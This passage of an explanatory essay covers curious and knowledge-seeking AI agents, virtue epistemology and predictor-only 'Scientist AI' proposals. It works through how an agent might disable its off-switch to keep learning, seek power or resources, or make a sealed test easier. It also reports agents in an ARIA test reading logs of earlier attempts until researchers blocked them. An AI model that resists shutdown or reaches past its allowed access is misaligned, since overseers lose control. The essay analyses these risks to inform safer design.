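A program can also earn reward for learning progress without getting better at predicting the things its designers care about. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose measuring progress on a fixed test that the program can't choose, train on or alter. The program earns reward when its error on the test falls and loses reward when the error rises.

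Suppose the error goes from 5 to 4, then to 4.5, then to 3. The rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the total improvement. The rewards always add up to the total improvement because each intermediate error is added once and subtracted once. If the designers rewarded improvements but didn't penalize losses, the program would receive 2.5, and it could keep collecting rewards indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same thing. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, a program rewarded this way received 1.42 while its actual performance got slightly worse.

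The same way of calculating reward limits how much reward noise can provide. If a model starts out 90 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads, its average error is about 1.74 bits. The best possible prediction, 50 per cent, has an average error of 1 bit. The total reward from the coin is therefore at most 0.74 bits, however long the model watches.

To test the proposal, Mittal and Gupta let programs choose what to practise on from 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of random noise. A program rewarded for prediction error spent 50 per cent of its practice on noise, while one rewarded for signed progress spent 22 per cent. But signed progress was only slightly better than random choice, which would put 25 per cent of practice on noise. Random choice led to an accuracy of 0.376, compared with 0.387 for signed progress.

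*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards an agent for improvements in its model instead of for the model's errors. In *Phasor Agents* (2026), bursts of reward for progress helped a network learn, but the same number of equally large bursts at random times did not.

Whoever writes the sealed test decides what is worth learning, so the program has no reason to keep opening red boxes whose patterns don't help with the test. Mittal and Gupta stress that their result is not a safety guarantee, since the test may leave out things people care about. The result also depends on the program being unable to alter the test, and a more capable agent might find a way to make the questions easier.

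### An agent that values only information

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace any observation of the world with one it has chosen. An ordinary reinforcement learner would use the box to show itself the maximum reward. An agent that values correct predictions would feed itself something predictable, and so build its own dark room. But an agent that values knowledge of the world would avoid relying on the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims informally and do not prove all of them.

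The agents in these arguments are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole world, so the agent wouldn't need a teacher to tell it how well it was doing.

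Orseau's first version valued observations it considered improbable. This works well in a world without randomness, where every surprise rules out some hypothesis. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that randomness creates noise that distracts the agent, much as static distracts a program rewarded for its errors. The later agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter describe in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) values expected information gain. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. They also show that it avoids traps it could never escape, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

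### Trying everything

That last result seems to conflict with a theorem in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that seek reward and must explore to find it. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. Suppose one of these agents has pressed a red button a hundred times with no good result. The argument then goes as follows:

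1. There is a computable world exactly like the real one so far, except that the next press brings the maximum reward forever.
2. Nothing the agent has observed rules this world out.
3. If the agent were in that world and never pressed again, it would always fall short of the best it could do.
4. So an agent that does well in every computable world has to press again. By the same reasoning, it must try everything again and again, without end.
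5. If chances to do something with at least a 1 per cent risk of destroying the agent keep coming up, it will take infinitely many of them. It has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500, and in the long run its destruction is certain.

The agent can escape destruction only if chances to destroy itself stop coming up. Cohen and his colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" in that case, because in the real world an agent that can't find a way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital where even pens are forbidden. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself but has everything it needs.

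The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that leads to almost perfect rewards forever. An agent that had found one could stop exploring. The theorem also includes no time limit, so an agent could run safely for a million years before the fatal experiment without contradicting it.

The least realistic requirement is that the agent do well in *every* computable world, however unlikely. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. AIXI can also stop exploring when the odds are poor. In one of their examples, a simplified version of AIXI can always get a reward of 0.5 from one action. A second action may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or it may never give any. At first, the agent assigns a probability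 of 50 per cent to the second action never giving a reward, and one early try is worth making. But if it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability rises to 99 per cent, and further tries aren't worth the lost reward.

The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the result about knowledge-seeking agents. It does cover some agents that explore as they do, such as Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. But Inq still seeks reward and meets the demanding standard. An agent that seeks only information can weigh what it might learn from a dangerous act against what it could no longer learn if it were destroyed.

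Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, which is safe only if the mentor acts safely. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to let the mentor choose an action when it expects to learn more from the result. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor choose falls towards zero.

### Is wanting only to know harmless?

A knowledge-seeking agent may not care whether a drug is safe or toxic, as long as it finds out. But because it plans a long series of experiments, it has a reason to keep its laboratory running. It therefore prefers some outcomes to others, namely those in which it learns more.

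This preference gives the agent reasons to want other things. Schmidhuber points out that his agent's expected total reward depends on how long the agent will last, so it can gain by extending its life. Ring and Orseau conclude that the threat of death would make a knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". An agent could also learn more with more computers, electricity and telescopes, including those that belong to others. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power so that they can control their own reward. A knowledge-seeker has less reason to fake its observations, but it has a similar incentive to gain power so that it can get better ones.

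Such an agent might learn a lot by cutting off a city's water supply to see what happened, so it might not protect people even though they are among the most complicated things it could study. Costello burned a match to find out whether it was dry. A knowledge-seeking agent would regret burning the match only if it could have learned more from an unburned one.

These arguments are about ideal agents, and much depends on how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit a minute from its instruments and knows that someone will switch it off in ten minutes. It could spend the first five minutes disabling the switch, learning nothing during that time. If it counts only what it learns in the next ten minutes, it will leave the switch alone, because disabling it would yield 5 bits rather than 10. If it counts the next 100 minutes, it will disable the switch and learn 95 bits rather than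 10. The two plans are equally good if it counts 15 minutes. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to disable the switch, but it also makes the agent a worse scientist, since it will skip work, such as calibration, whose benefits come later.

Limiting the agent's actions also helps. The controller in the room of boxes can only open boxes, so it can't disable a switch however far ahead it plans. This protection disappears if someone connects the controller to the internet to let it learn faster.

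Another safeguard is to give the agent only a few things to learn. An agent that wants to know only about the four levers will finish after four minutes and have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off after ten. But this works so well only because each lever settles its question at once. If the levers were less reliable, the agent could always become slightly more certain by pulling them again. The woman who kept checking her back door stopped when another check was no longer worth leaving a warm bed for. An agent that values only information has no such competing reason to stop, so its designers have to penalize further checks or tell it when to stop.

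## Must a good inquirer care about the answer?

An agent that values only information may go to great lengths to get more of it. A more familiar inquirer is the opposite, such as a doctor who has lost all curiosity about her patients but still orders the right blood tests, reads the results carefully and treats the infection because it is her job. Some philosophers think she lacks something a good inquirer needs, even if she never makes a mistake.

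The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains that virtue epistemologists mainly evaluate people and communities, whereas traditional theories of knowledge start from single beliefs. Virtue epistemologists disagree about whether an intellectual virtue has to include a motive.

### A motive as well as a result

Linda Zagzebski models intellectual virtues on moral ones. A kind person wants to help others and usually succeeds. Someone who means well but keeps hurting people's feelings isn't kind, and neither is someone who helps only for money. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Zagzebski thinks every intellectual virtue likewise has two components, a motive and reliable success. An open-minded person wants the truth, considers other people's views for that reason, and is good at doing so. By this standard, the doctor lacks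 the virtue of carefulness even though she does what a careful person would do.

Ernest Sosa, who introduced intellectual virtues into modern epistemology in 1980, requires only competence. He describes a virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error", so good eyesight, a good memory and the doctor's skill at reading blood tests all qualify. Philosophers who share this view are called virtue reliabilists. John Greco, another reliabilist, brings in the motive indirectly by requiring that a person's belief come from dispositions she shows when she is trying to believe the truth.

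Zagzebski also defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which seems too demanding. If the lights go out while someone is working at night, he knows at once that the room has gone dark, and his character has nothing to do with it. In *Responses* (Zagzebski 2000), she suggests that simple perception of this sort may be only "low-grade knowledge". She also rejects Greco's claim that a reliable person can have knowledge without the motive. In Zagzebski's view, even a mathematical genius doesn't know her results if she can say nothing about how she reached them. Many philosophers would disagree, but Zagzebski could be wrong about knowledge and still be right that the doctor falls short as an inquirer.

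### When the truth is hard to reach

Jason Baehr argues that even reliabilists must attend to character. In *Educating for Intellectual Virtues*, he points out that people can find out what a room looks like without much effort, but may need tenacity to establish the details of an ancient event, or open-mindedness to see that an argument undermines a cherished belief. In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), he describes a historian who accepts evidence against her own acclaimed work, and a biologist who explains a change in birds' migration by studying their new winter habitat closely enough to notice details that most people would miss. If a virtue is whatever explains why someone reached the truth, open-mindedness and carefulness are virtues by the reliabilists' own standard.

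A reliabilist might reply that eyesight produces beliefs but carefulness doesn't. Baehr answers that we can't neatly separate the two, because the biologist's carefulness largely consists in what he looks at and sees.

This is a good argument for careful and open-minded conduct, but it doesn't show that inquirers need the motive. Suppose a second historian finds the same evidence against her own book, and admits her mistake only because a rival will visit the archive next month and would expose her. She reads the documents just as carefully and draws the same conclusion. The motive matters most when nobody else will check the evidence. If the rival cancels his trip, the second historian has a reason to keep quiet about the documents, while the first still wants people to know what happened.

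Wanting the truth isn't enough, either. James Montmarquet, another virtue epistemologist, points out that a dogmatist or fanatic may want it too, so he adds impartiality, sobriety and courage. The first historian wants to know what happened, but she probably also hopes that her book was right. Only the desire to know is part of the virtue, and open-mindedness partly consists in not letting the hope interfere.

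### Asking well without curiosity

Lani Watson has developed the most detailed account of what makes someone good at asking questions. A good questioner, according to Watson (2018), in *Educating for Good Questioning*, "acts competently in order to elicit worthwhile information". This gives two criteria:

- She asks the right source, at the right time and place, and in the right way. At a crime scene, it is no use asking the detective's three-year-old daughter whether anyone has checked for fingerprints.
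- She asks for information worth having. The detective could tell her what she had for lunch, but that won't help with the crime.

The criteria affect each other. If the child is the only person there, a good questioner will ask something a three-year-old might know. She can question well without getting an answer, since a witness may refuse to speak. She may even know the answer already, as teachers often do when they question a class.

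Watson treats good questioning as a skill, and skills don't require any particular motive. A pianist who plays only for money can still be skilled. *Inquisitiveness*, by contrast, is a virtue that requires both the skill and a sincere wish to know or understand more. In *Social Inquisitiveness*, Cabral (2024) restates Watson's account as four norms. An inquisitive person sincerely wants to learn from the answer, asks about something worthwhile, chooses a suitable occasion and source, and asks clearly. The doctor can meet the last three, so she can be a good questioner without being inquisitive.

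Curiosity might still make her better at her work by keeping her at it. Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, imagines a research team that works only for money, promotion or reputation. Its members may lose interest once they get their pay rise or learn that they won't be promoted. Rewards can also weaken an existing interest. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper and colleagues promised nursery-school children who liked drawing a certificate for it. These children later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as other children did. Watson acknowledges that the effects of rewards are complicated and that most of the research comes from classrooms. A hospital also pays its doctors every month, so their reward doesn't run out.

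Some people inquire without being paid to. Baehr's example is Frederick Douglass, whose master forbade him to learn to read while he was enslaved in Maryland. Douglass took a book with him on errands, hurried through part of the errand to leave time for a lesson, and gave bread to poor white boys who taught him. Baehr thinks this shows a deep desire for knowledge. Douglass also saw reading as a way to freedom, so his motives were probably mixed, but they could not have come from pay or prizes.

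### Staking years on a hunch

Michael Polanyi thought that caring about a problem also helps a scientist to choose it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argues that people know more than they can put into words. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn he needs is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi calls such knowledge *tacit*, and thinks scientists use it to recognise a promising problem.

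He also thinks that science depends on *intellectual passions*. There are far too many facts to study, and a scientist's excitement helps her to pick out those that matter. Colapietro, in *Intellectual Passions, Heuristic Virtues, and Shared Practices*, says that Polanyi valued formal methods but wouldn't let them crowd out a sense of beauty or of personal obligation, which no one can formalise. His case for commitment can be set out as follows:

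1. The known facts and the rules of method don't determine which problem is promising.
2. A scientist still has to choose one, and may have to work on it for years before anyone can prove that there is something to find.
3. So someone has to stake a judgement that the rules don't justify.
4. Nobody can do this without a passionate conviction that she is on the track of a hidden reality.
5. So science needs people with such convictions.

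The first three steps are plausible. The logic of questions couldn't give the detective a reason to ignore the grains of sand on Brighton beach. Copernicus's followers also had to work for a long time without proof. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, but no astronomer measured this shift until the 1830s, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory.

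The fourth step is much weaker. Passion can mislead, as Polanyi knew. Kepler was as excited about fitting the planets' spheres to the regular solids as about the sun-centred system, and he was wrong about the solids. More importantly, a scientist can spend years on an idea that she gives only a one-in-five chance of being true, because nobody else is pursuing it. Polanyi could reply that no rule gave her the figure of one in five. That may be true, but it shows only that she needs trained judgement, which is step 3. Even if nobody can write down the rules for a judgement, it doesn't have to come from someone with a conviction. Computer programs learn to recognise faces from examples, although no programmer could state the rules they use.

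### Four researchers and a prize

Kitcher's chemists divided their work usefully because each of them wanted the prize. He and Michael Strevens have argued that scientists who want credit can even do this better than scientists who want only the truth. Suppose four researchers are looking for the cause of a disease. It is a bacterium with probability 0.6 and a virus with probability 0.4. Anyone who looks for the right kind of organism has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. What they do depends on what they want:

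- **Each wants to find the cause herself.** Her chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent if she looks for a bacterium and 20 per cent if she looks for a virus. All four look for a bacterium, and the chance that at least one of them finds the cause is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 56 per cent.
- **Each wants the prize for finding it first.** If all four look for a bacterium, each has about a 14 per cent chance of the prize. One of them can raise hers to 20 per cent by switching to viruses. The other three then have 17.5 per cent each, and a second researcher who switched would have only 15, so they stay. The group's chance is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 72.5 per cent.
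- **Each wants somebody to find it.** A second researcher now switches too, because that raises the group's chance to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 75 per cent.

The prize does much better than the wish to find the truth oneself, and slightly worse than the wish that someone find it. This shows that ambition can partly make up for a lack of concern about what the whole community knows, not that scientists should care less about truth. With different numbers, the prize might do better or worse. Strevens adds a reason for giving all the credit to whoever is first: a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society.

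### Character and company

Virtue epistemologists expect virtues to be stable traits, but people's conduct depends heavily on their circumstances. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the actors' answer about a third of the time, although people almost never made such mistakes alone. The philosopher Mark Alfano has used such experiments to argue that few people have the stable intellectual virtues that Zagzebski and Baehr describe.

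Virtue epistemologists can reply that virtue is rare, and that about a quarter of Asch's participants never conformed. But Asch also found that people conformed much less when just one actor gave the right answer. A community that makes sure somebody dissents may therefore need less courage from everyone else.

Cabral similarly argues that a class can question well even if its members lack the virtue of inquisitiveness. In one example, most of the students don't know when to ask a question, but the teacher makes it clear by pausing at the end of each argument. Inquisitive students can also form a class that questions badly. If 25 of them each ask two reasonable questions, the teacher may never finish the lesson. Cabral still requires the members of an inquisitive community to share the value of good questioning, but he allows that they might do so only while they are in class together.

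So an inquiry can go well even if some of the inquirers don't care about the answer, but it is harder to see how it could if nobody did. The four researchers' prize works only if it goes to someone who has really found the cause. If the judges can't tell a discovery from a fake, a researcher who wants only the prize may as well fake one. The judges could work for pay too, but then someone has to make their pay depend on judging correctly. In medicine, patients have a reason to insist on this because they want to get well, which is not the same as loving truth. Colapietro thinks sciences are always open to corruption, from inside and outside, and stay sound only if conscientious practitioners protect them.

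It also matters who in the community has the motive. No committee can reward the historian for reporting documents that only she has seen. Nobody knows in advance which box will contain the awkward evidence, so a community can't just appoint a few people to care about the truth and let everyone else work for money.

### Virtues for machines

Dirzyte and Patapas (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence be Socratic?*, propose an ideal for AI called "Socratic Intelligence", which combines curiosity, critical self-awareness, the analysis of assumptions, skill in dialogue, and intellectual humility. They suggest that language models and tutoring programs designed this way could help people learn and could also examine their own computations. They do not show that any existing system has these traits.

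Whether a program could have these virtues depends on the theory of virtue. On a view like Sosa's, a program would only need to express doubt reliably when it was likely to be wrong. Zagzebski's view also requires a motive. A reward for learning may partly serve as a motive, but a program with such a reward may abandon a hard question for an easier one. Zagzebski says that her theory is about *human* knowledge and that other intelligent species might have different virtues, so it doesn't settle the matter for machines.

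A tutoring program could have something close to Watson's skill without being curious, just as a teacher can ask questions to which she already knows the answers. It is harder to be sure that a program is humble, because engineers can reward it for admitting its mistakes only where they can find those mistakes themselves. A program trained this way might behave like either historian, and the engineers could not tell which from the cases they had checked.

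## Can a system that only predicts ask good questions?

A predictor returns probabilities for other people's queries and chooses neither queries nor actions. Engineers who can't check a program's motives may prefer to build a predictor, because it seems to have none. It doesn't ask questions itself, but asking a good question involves several tasks, and a predictor can help with most of them.

### Four jobs

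A grower finds her tomato seedlings wilting. She thinks a fungus and salty water are equally likely causes, and she wants to know which it is. She has four jobs to do:

1. *Generate* candidate questions. It has to occur to somebody that she could give a few seedlings rainwater for a week and see whether they recover.
2. *Score* the candidates by how much each is likely to tell her.
3. *Choose* one.
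4. *Act* to get the answer, which here means collecting rainwater and waiting.

A predictor can supply nearly everything that scoring requires. The grower asks it how likely the seedlings are to recover on rainwater if the cause is salt, and how likely if it is a fungus. If the answers are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, and she thinks the two causes equally likely, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Repainting the greenhouse scores 0 because recovery afterwards would be equally likely under either cause. She can calculate these scores in a spreadsheet, without giving the predictor any information about her purpose.

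Choosing can be simpler still, since "take the highest score" is an instruction the parking clerk could follow.

Generating questions is harder than scoring them, because a predictor in the strict sense only scores the candidates it is given and can't help with a question that nobody has thought of. But people can turn a predictor into a generator by using it to estimate how likely each possible next word is in, for example, a plant pathologist's notes, picking a word at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Language models produce text this way. The resulting questions will mostly be ones that pathologists already ask, though scoring can remove the useless ones.

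Acting is the only job a predictor can't do at all. Like Chip with his implant, it never asks any source a question, so the grower is the one who inquires.

A perfect predictor would make her fourth job much easier. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to understand how it arrived at its predictions. Scientists would also have to decide which of the endless possible experiments to ask about.

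### Understanding without preference

The most detailed plan for such a system is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, is now trying to build it. In the 2025 version, one part generates theories that might explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging their predictions, giving more weight to likelier theories. If the seedlings have a 90 per cent chance of recovery under the salt theory and a 10 per cent chance under the fungus theory, and the theories are equally likely, the answer is 50 per cent.

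Fornasiere and colleagues, writing for LawZero in 2026, count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns how often things happen has no such preference, but it does have one if its designers give double weight to one category.

To keep preferences out of the system, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a training rule called *consequence invariance*, which bars training from using any information about what a prediction brought about. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If training rewarded the system because its forecast came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. During training, engineers would also ask the system how likely an event would be if it gave each of several different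 answers. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make sure the system evaluates these hypothetical questions accurately.

In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) adds that training must not aim at how accurate the system will be once it is in use. A system trained to be accurate next year would have a reason to influence the engineers who decide how much computing power it gets, and might also have a reason to make the world easier to predict, as in the dark-room problem.

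Bengio also argues that predictors with hidden goals are too rare for training to produce one by accident. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough against a decent opponent, and a player makes about a hundred moves, so random play would win with a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He thinks that predictors that skew their answers to achieve a goal are similarly rare among all possible predictors. But accurate predictors are extremely rare too, and training finds them because it searches for them. The argument therefore depends on assurance that training never favours a hidden goal, which must come mostly from consequence invariance.

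### What the proposals say about experiments

The 2025 paper gives the Scientist AI a large part in choosing experiments. It describes research as a cycle in which the system forms theories from data, proposes experiments that would distinguish between them, and receives the new results as further data. People carry out the experiments or simulate them. To learn which experiments are informative, the system would practise on results that it makes up itself:

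1. Draw a candidate experiment, such as the rainwater test.
2. Draw a theory, with more plausible theories coming up more often. Suppose it is the salt theory.
3. Draw a result from what that theory predicts. Suppose the seedlings recover.
4. Divide the probability of this result according to the theory by its overall probability, and take the logarithm. Here that is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits.

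If the seedlings had failed to recover, the last step would have given log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. Over many draws the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, the same figure the grower worked out. One neural network learns to estimate these averages, and another learns to propose experiments with higher estimates, but a person must still decide to run a test in a greenhouse.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions two dangers at this stage. Some informative experiments would be harmful or unethical, so the Scientist AI should also estimate the harm and filter them out. The system might also propose tampering with its own sources of information. To prevent this, the paper suggests excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

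LawZero's 2026 essay is much more cautious. It divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and questions, and an estimator, which returns probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator checks them. Questions therefore come from the part of the system that people need not trust. But the essay also says that the Scientist AI runs no experiments and has no desire for understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all the past observations equally well, it averages over them and does not try to find out which is right. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a user has no channel for giving it a drive to settle the matter by experiment.

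Bengio's talk suggests how the two positions fit together. He compares the system to a theoretical scientist, who plans no experiments, and says that people can use it later to plan them. On this reading, people choose the experiments, using the system's answers. The remark about having no channel is then true only in a narrow sense. The grower can't make the system want to know what is wrong with her seedlings, but she can use two queries per test to find out which test would best identify the problem.

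She might have more trouble getting it to suggest tests. The essay proposes barring the public from asking how agents would behave, because someone could use such questions to find out how an expert would make a drug or a weapon. That restriction would also stop her from asking what a good plant pathologist would try next.

### Who supplies the target?

Critics of the separation can argue that expected information gain is always information *about* something, which somebody has to choose. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. Existing programs can propose materials with almost any specified property. But before starting the program, human scientists have to judge what is holding the field back, and therefore whether to ask for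 a material that conducts ions well, stays stable where it touches other parts of the battery, or is easy to manufacture.

The 2025 paper makes "theories that explain the data" the target, but this doesn't avoid the problem. There are theories about everything, including the sand on Brighton beach, and a system with limited computing power can't pursue them all. The paper says that the system will favour theories that are useful in whatever areas people choose to focus on during training, so those people's interests influence which theories it pursues before anyone proposes an experiment.

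This objection is correct, but it shows only that a predictor needs an aim from outside. The grower can supply one, and the predictor doesn't have to share her wish to save her tomatoes.

Even if a predictor can't find worthwhile targets for itself, it could predict which ones people would think worthwhile. Krenn and Champion describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders rated ideas that a program had generated. The project now has over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. A predictor might forecast the ratings without such an explanation and without finding anything interesting itself. Bisht and colleagues similarly recommend training systems on public peer reviews, especially reviews of research proposals, because these record how scientists judge an idea before they know the result. In both cases the standard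 comes from the raters or reviewers and reflects their fashions and blind spots.

Bisht and colleagues think a truly autonomous scientist would have to select its own problems, and they treat its dependence on people as a limitation to overcome, while Krenn and Champion expect people to go on setting the broad directions and dividing up the resources even if artificial scientists can explore without help, because those decisions also depend on ethics and on what a society needs. Krenn and Champion seem right. If Kitcher is right that no ranking of truths is independent of what people care about, a machine can't discover the correct ranking by being cleverer. It has to rank them by either people's priorities or its own.

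### Inquiry inside the machine

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. One of his reasons applies even to a predictor that never acts on the world. Thinking takes time, so an intelligent system has to choose what to think about, and choosing well is the sort of thing agents do.

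Even the Scientist AI must consider some explanations and ignore others, because it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play from them. Similarly, a system may know how likely grass is to be wet after rain and still be unable to calculate exactly how likely it is to have rained when the grass is wet, because it would have to consider every other way the grass could have got wet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares searching for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor sight and only an altimeter. The searcher can use the mountains she has found to guess where to try next, but she can never be sure that she hasn't missed one.

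So the four jobs come up again inside the machine, which has to think of a theory, estimate how promising it is, pick it out and spend time on it. It may be reasonable to call this inquiry, since it has an aim, answering the query, and a criterion for selecting computations. Whether it also involves a preference about outcomes in the world depends on what the system does when it meets an obstacle, as with the clerk and the locked cabinet. A chess program examines promising lines first and plays the best move it has found when its time runs out. A predictor that likewise returns its best estimate at the deadline has shown no such preference, but one that takes over another computer to finish the calculation has shown one.

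The 2025 design is meant to produce the first kind of behaviour. Training adjusts only the system's internal settings, with no feedback from the world, and each query goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier queries. Gwern's point still partly applies, because engineers may find that the best way to choose computations is to reward whatever eventually leads to good answers. The more steps there are between a choice and its reward, the harder it is to be sure what the system has learned to pursue.

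### Ten trials or two thousand

Gwern also argued that a system which chooses its own data will learn faster than one that takes the data it is given. The advantage can be very large. Suppose the grower has found that salt is the problem and wants to know how much her seedlings can tolerate. Every seedling thrives below some threshold between 0 and 1 per cent and wilts above it. She wants to locate the threshold within an interval 0.001 wide.

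- **She chooses the concentrations.** She tries 0.5. If the seedling wilts, she tries 0.25, and if it thrives, 0.75. Each trial halves the interval, so after ten trials its width is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.
- **She gets concentrations at random.** After *n* trials, the nearest one below the threshold is on average about 1/*n* away, and so is the nearest one above. The interval is therefore about 2/*n* wide, and she needs roughly 2,000 trials.

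For an interval of a millionth, she would need 20 chosen trials or about two million random ones.

This is a serious problem for a system that relies on past data, if nobody else runs any trials. But it doesn't show that whoever chooses the trials must care how they turn out. "Try the middle" is a fixed rule, and someone following it has no reason to want the threshold to be high or low. The grower could also get the rule from a predictor, just by asking at what concentration a seedling is 50 per cent likely to wilt. This works because the threshold fully determines each trial's result, so the most informative trial is the one whose result is hardest to predict.

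A critic may object that growing a seedling and reporting back ten times slows everything down, but the grower can save time by running more trials at once. If she starts with 31 evenly spaced concentrations, she divides the range into 32 parts. Testing another 31 inside the right part divides it into 32 again, which narrows the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. That takes 62 trials instead of ten, but only two rounds. Gwern argues on economic grounds that competitors will remove the grower because she adds delay and expense. He may be right about what people will build, but his argument doesn't establish what good questions require.

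Bisection also needs a memory, because each trial depends on earlier results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query can turn it into an agent. But Bisht and colleagues think an artificial scientist needs a lasting record of its beliefs and changing objectives, which it would use to pick each experiment by expected information gain. The seedling grower needs to record only two numbers, the ends of the current interval, and can keep them in a notebook. A long investigation needs a much fuller record, which the people keeping it may stop reading.

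Some critics of the Scientist AI say that nobody can learn what causes what without acting. In a grower's records, wilting seedlings might get more water than healthy ones, either because the water harms them or because growers water plants that look ill. More records of the same kind may never settle which, though records of whether the watering or the wilting came first would help. The surest way to find out is to change the watering. That is a good reason for somebody to experiment, but the grower can do it instead of the predictor.

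Others object that a predictor becomes part of an agent as soon as people act on its answers. A program that only rates chess moves will beat most people if someone always plays the move it rates highest. In the same way, a predictor and the people who run whatever test it scores highest together form a system that experiments. This is true, so people can't judge the safety of the whole system by looking only at the predictor. But the predictor still differs from an agent, which picks its outputs for their effects and so will say different things to people who would respond differently. The predictor gives the rainwater test the same score, 0.53 bits, whether or not the grower intends to run it.

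The difference is less reassuring when people ask for a long plan instead of a single test. A plan for curing a disease might include building a powerful agent to do the work. The 2025 paper concedes that requests for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even if nobody rewarded the system for anything.

### How well do current systems choose?

Nobody has yet tested a finished Scientist AI. The available evidence is about language models trained further to follow instructions and use tools, so it bears only indirectly on what a pure predictor could do.

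The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran one of the more direct tests. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, June 2026) describes a system called Albert, which divides the work much as the grower's list does. A "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" chooses which to pursue, and a "Technician" carries out the experiment and may not make its own plan. Rowstron and Chadha put Albert into five virtual worlds, each with three to six instruments and about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours to find the rules.

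Results varied considerably between worlds. In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring was generous, because it counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize false rules. Even so, the worlds' rules were unfamiliar, so it is unlikely that the models were just remembering textbooks.

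In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Rowstron and Chadha point out that this wasn't irrational, since old logs are useful evidence about the rules, and they responded by blocking access to them. This is a small example of why the job of acting needs limits, because the agents' only reason to avoid the logs was that the researchers wanted them to experiment.

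A second test asked Albert to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the fifteenth lowered the score. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Which model asked better questions depends on how much each extra experiment lowers the score, and ARIA set that amount. Giving Albert code or a memory of past strategies brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. Some models used code to plan a few careful trials, while others wrote huge searches that ran out of time.

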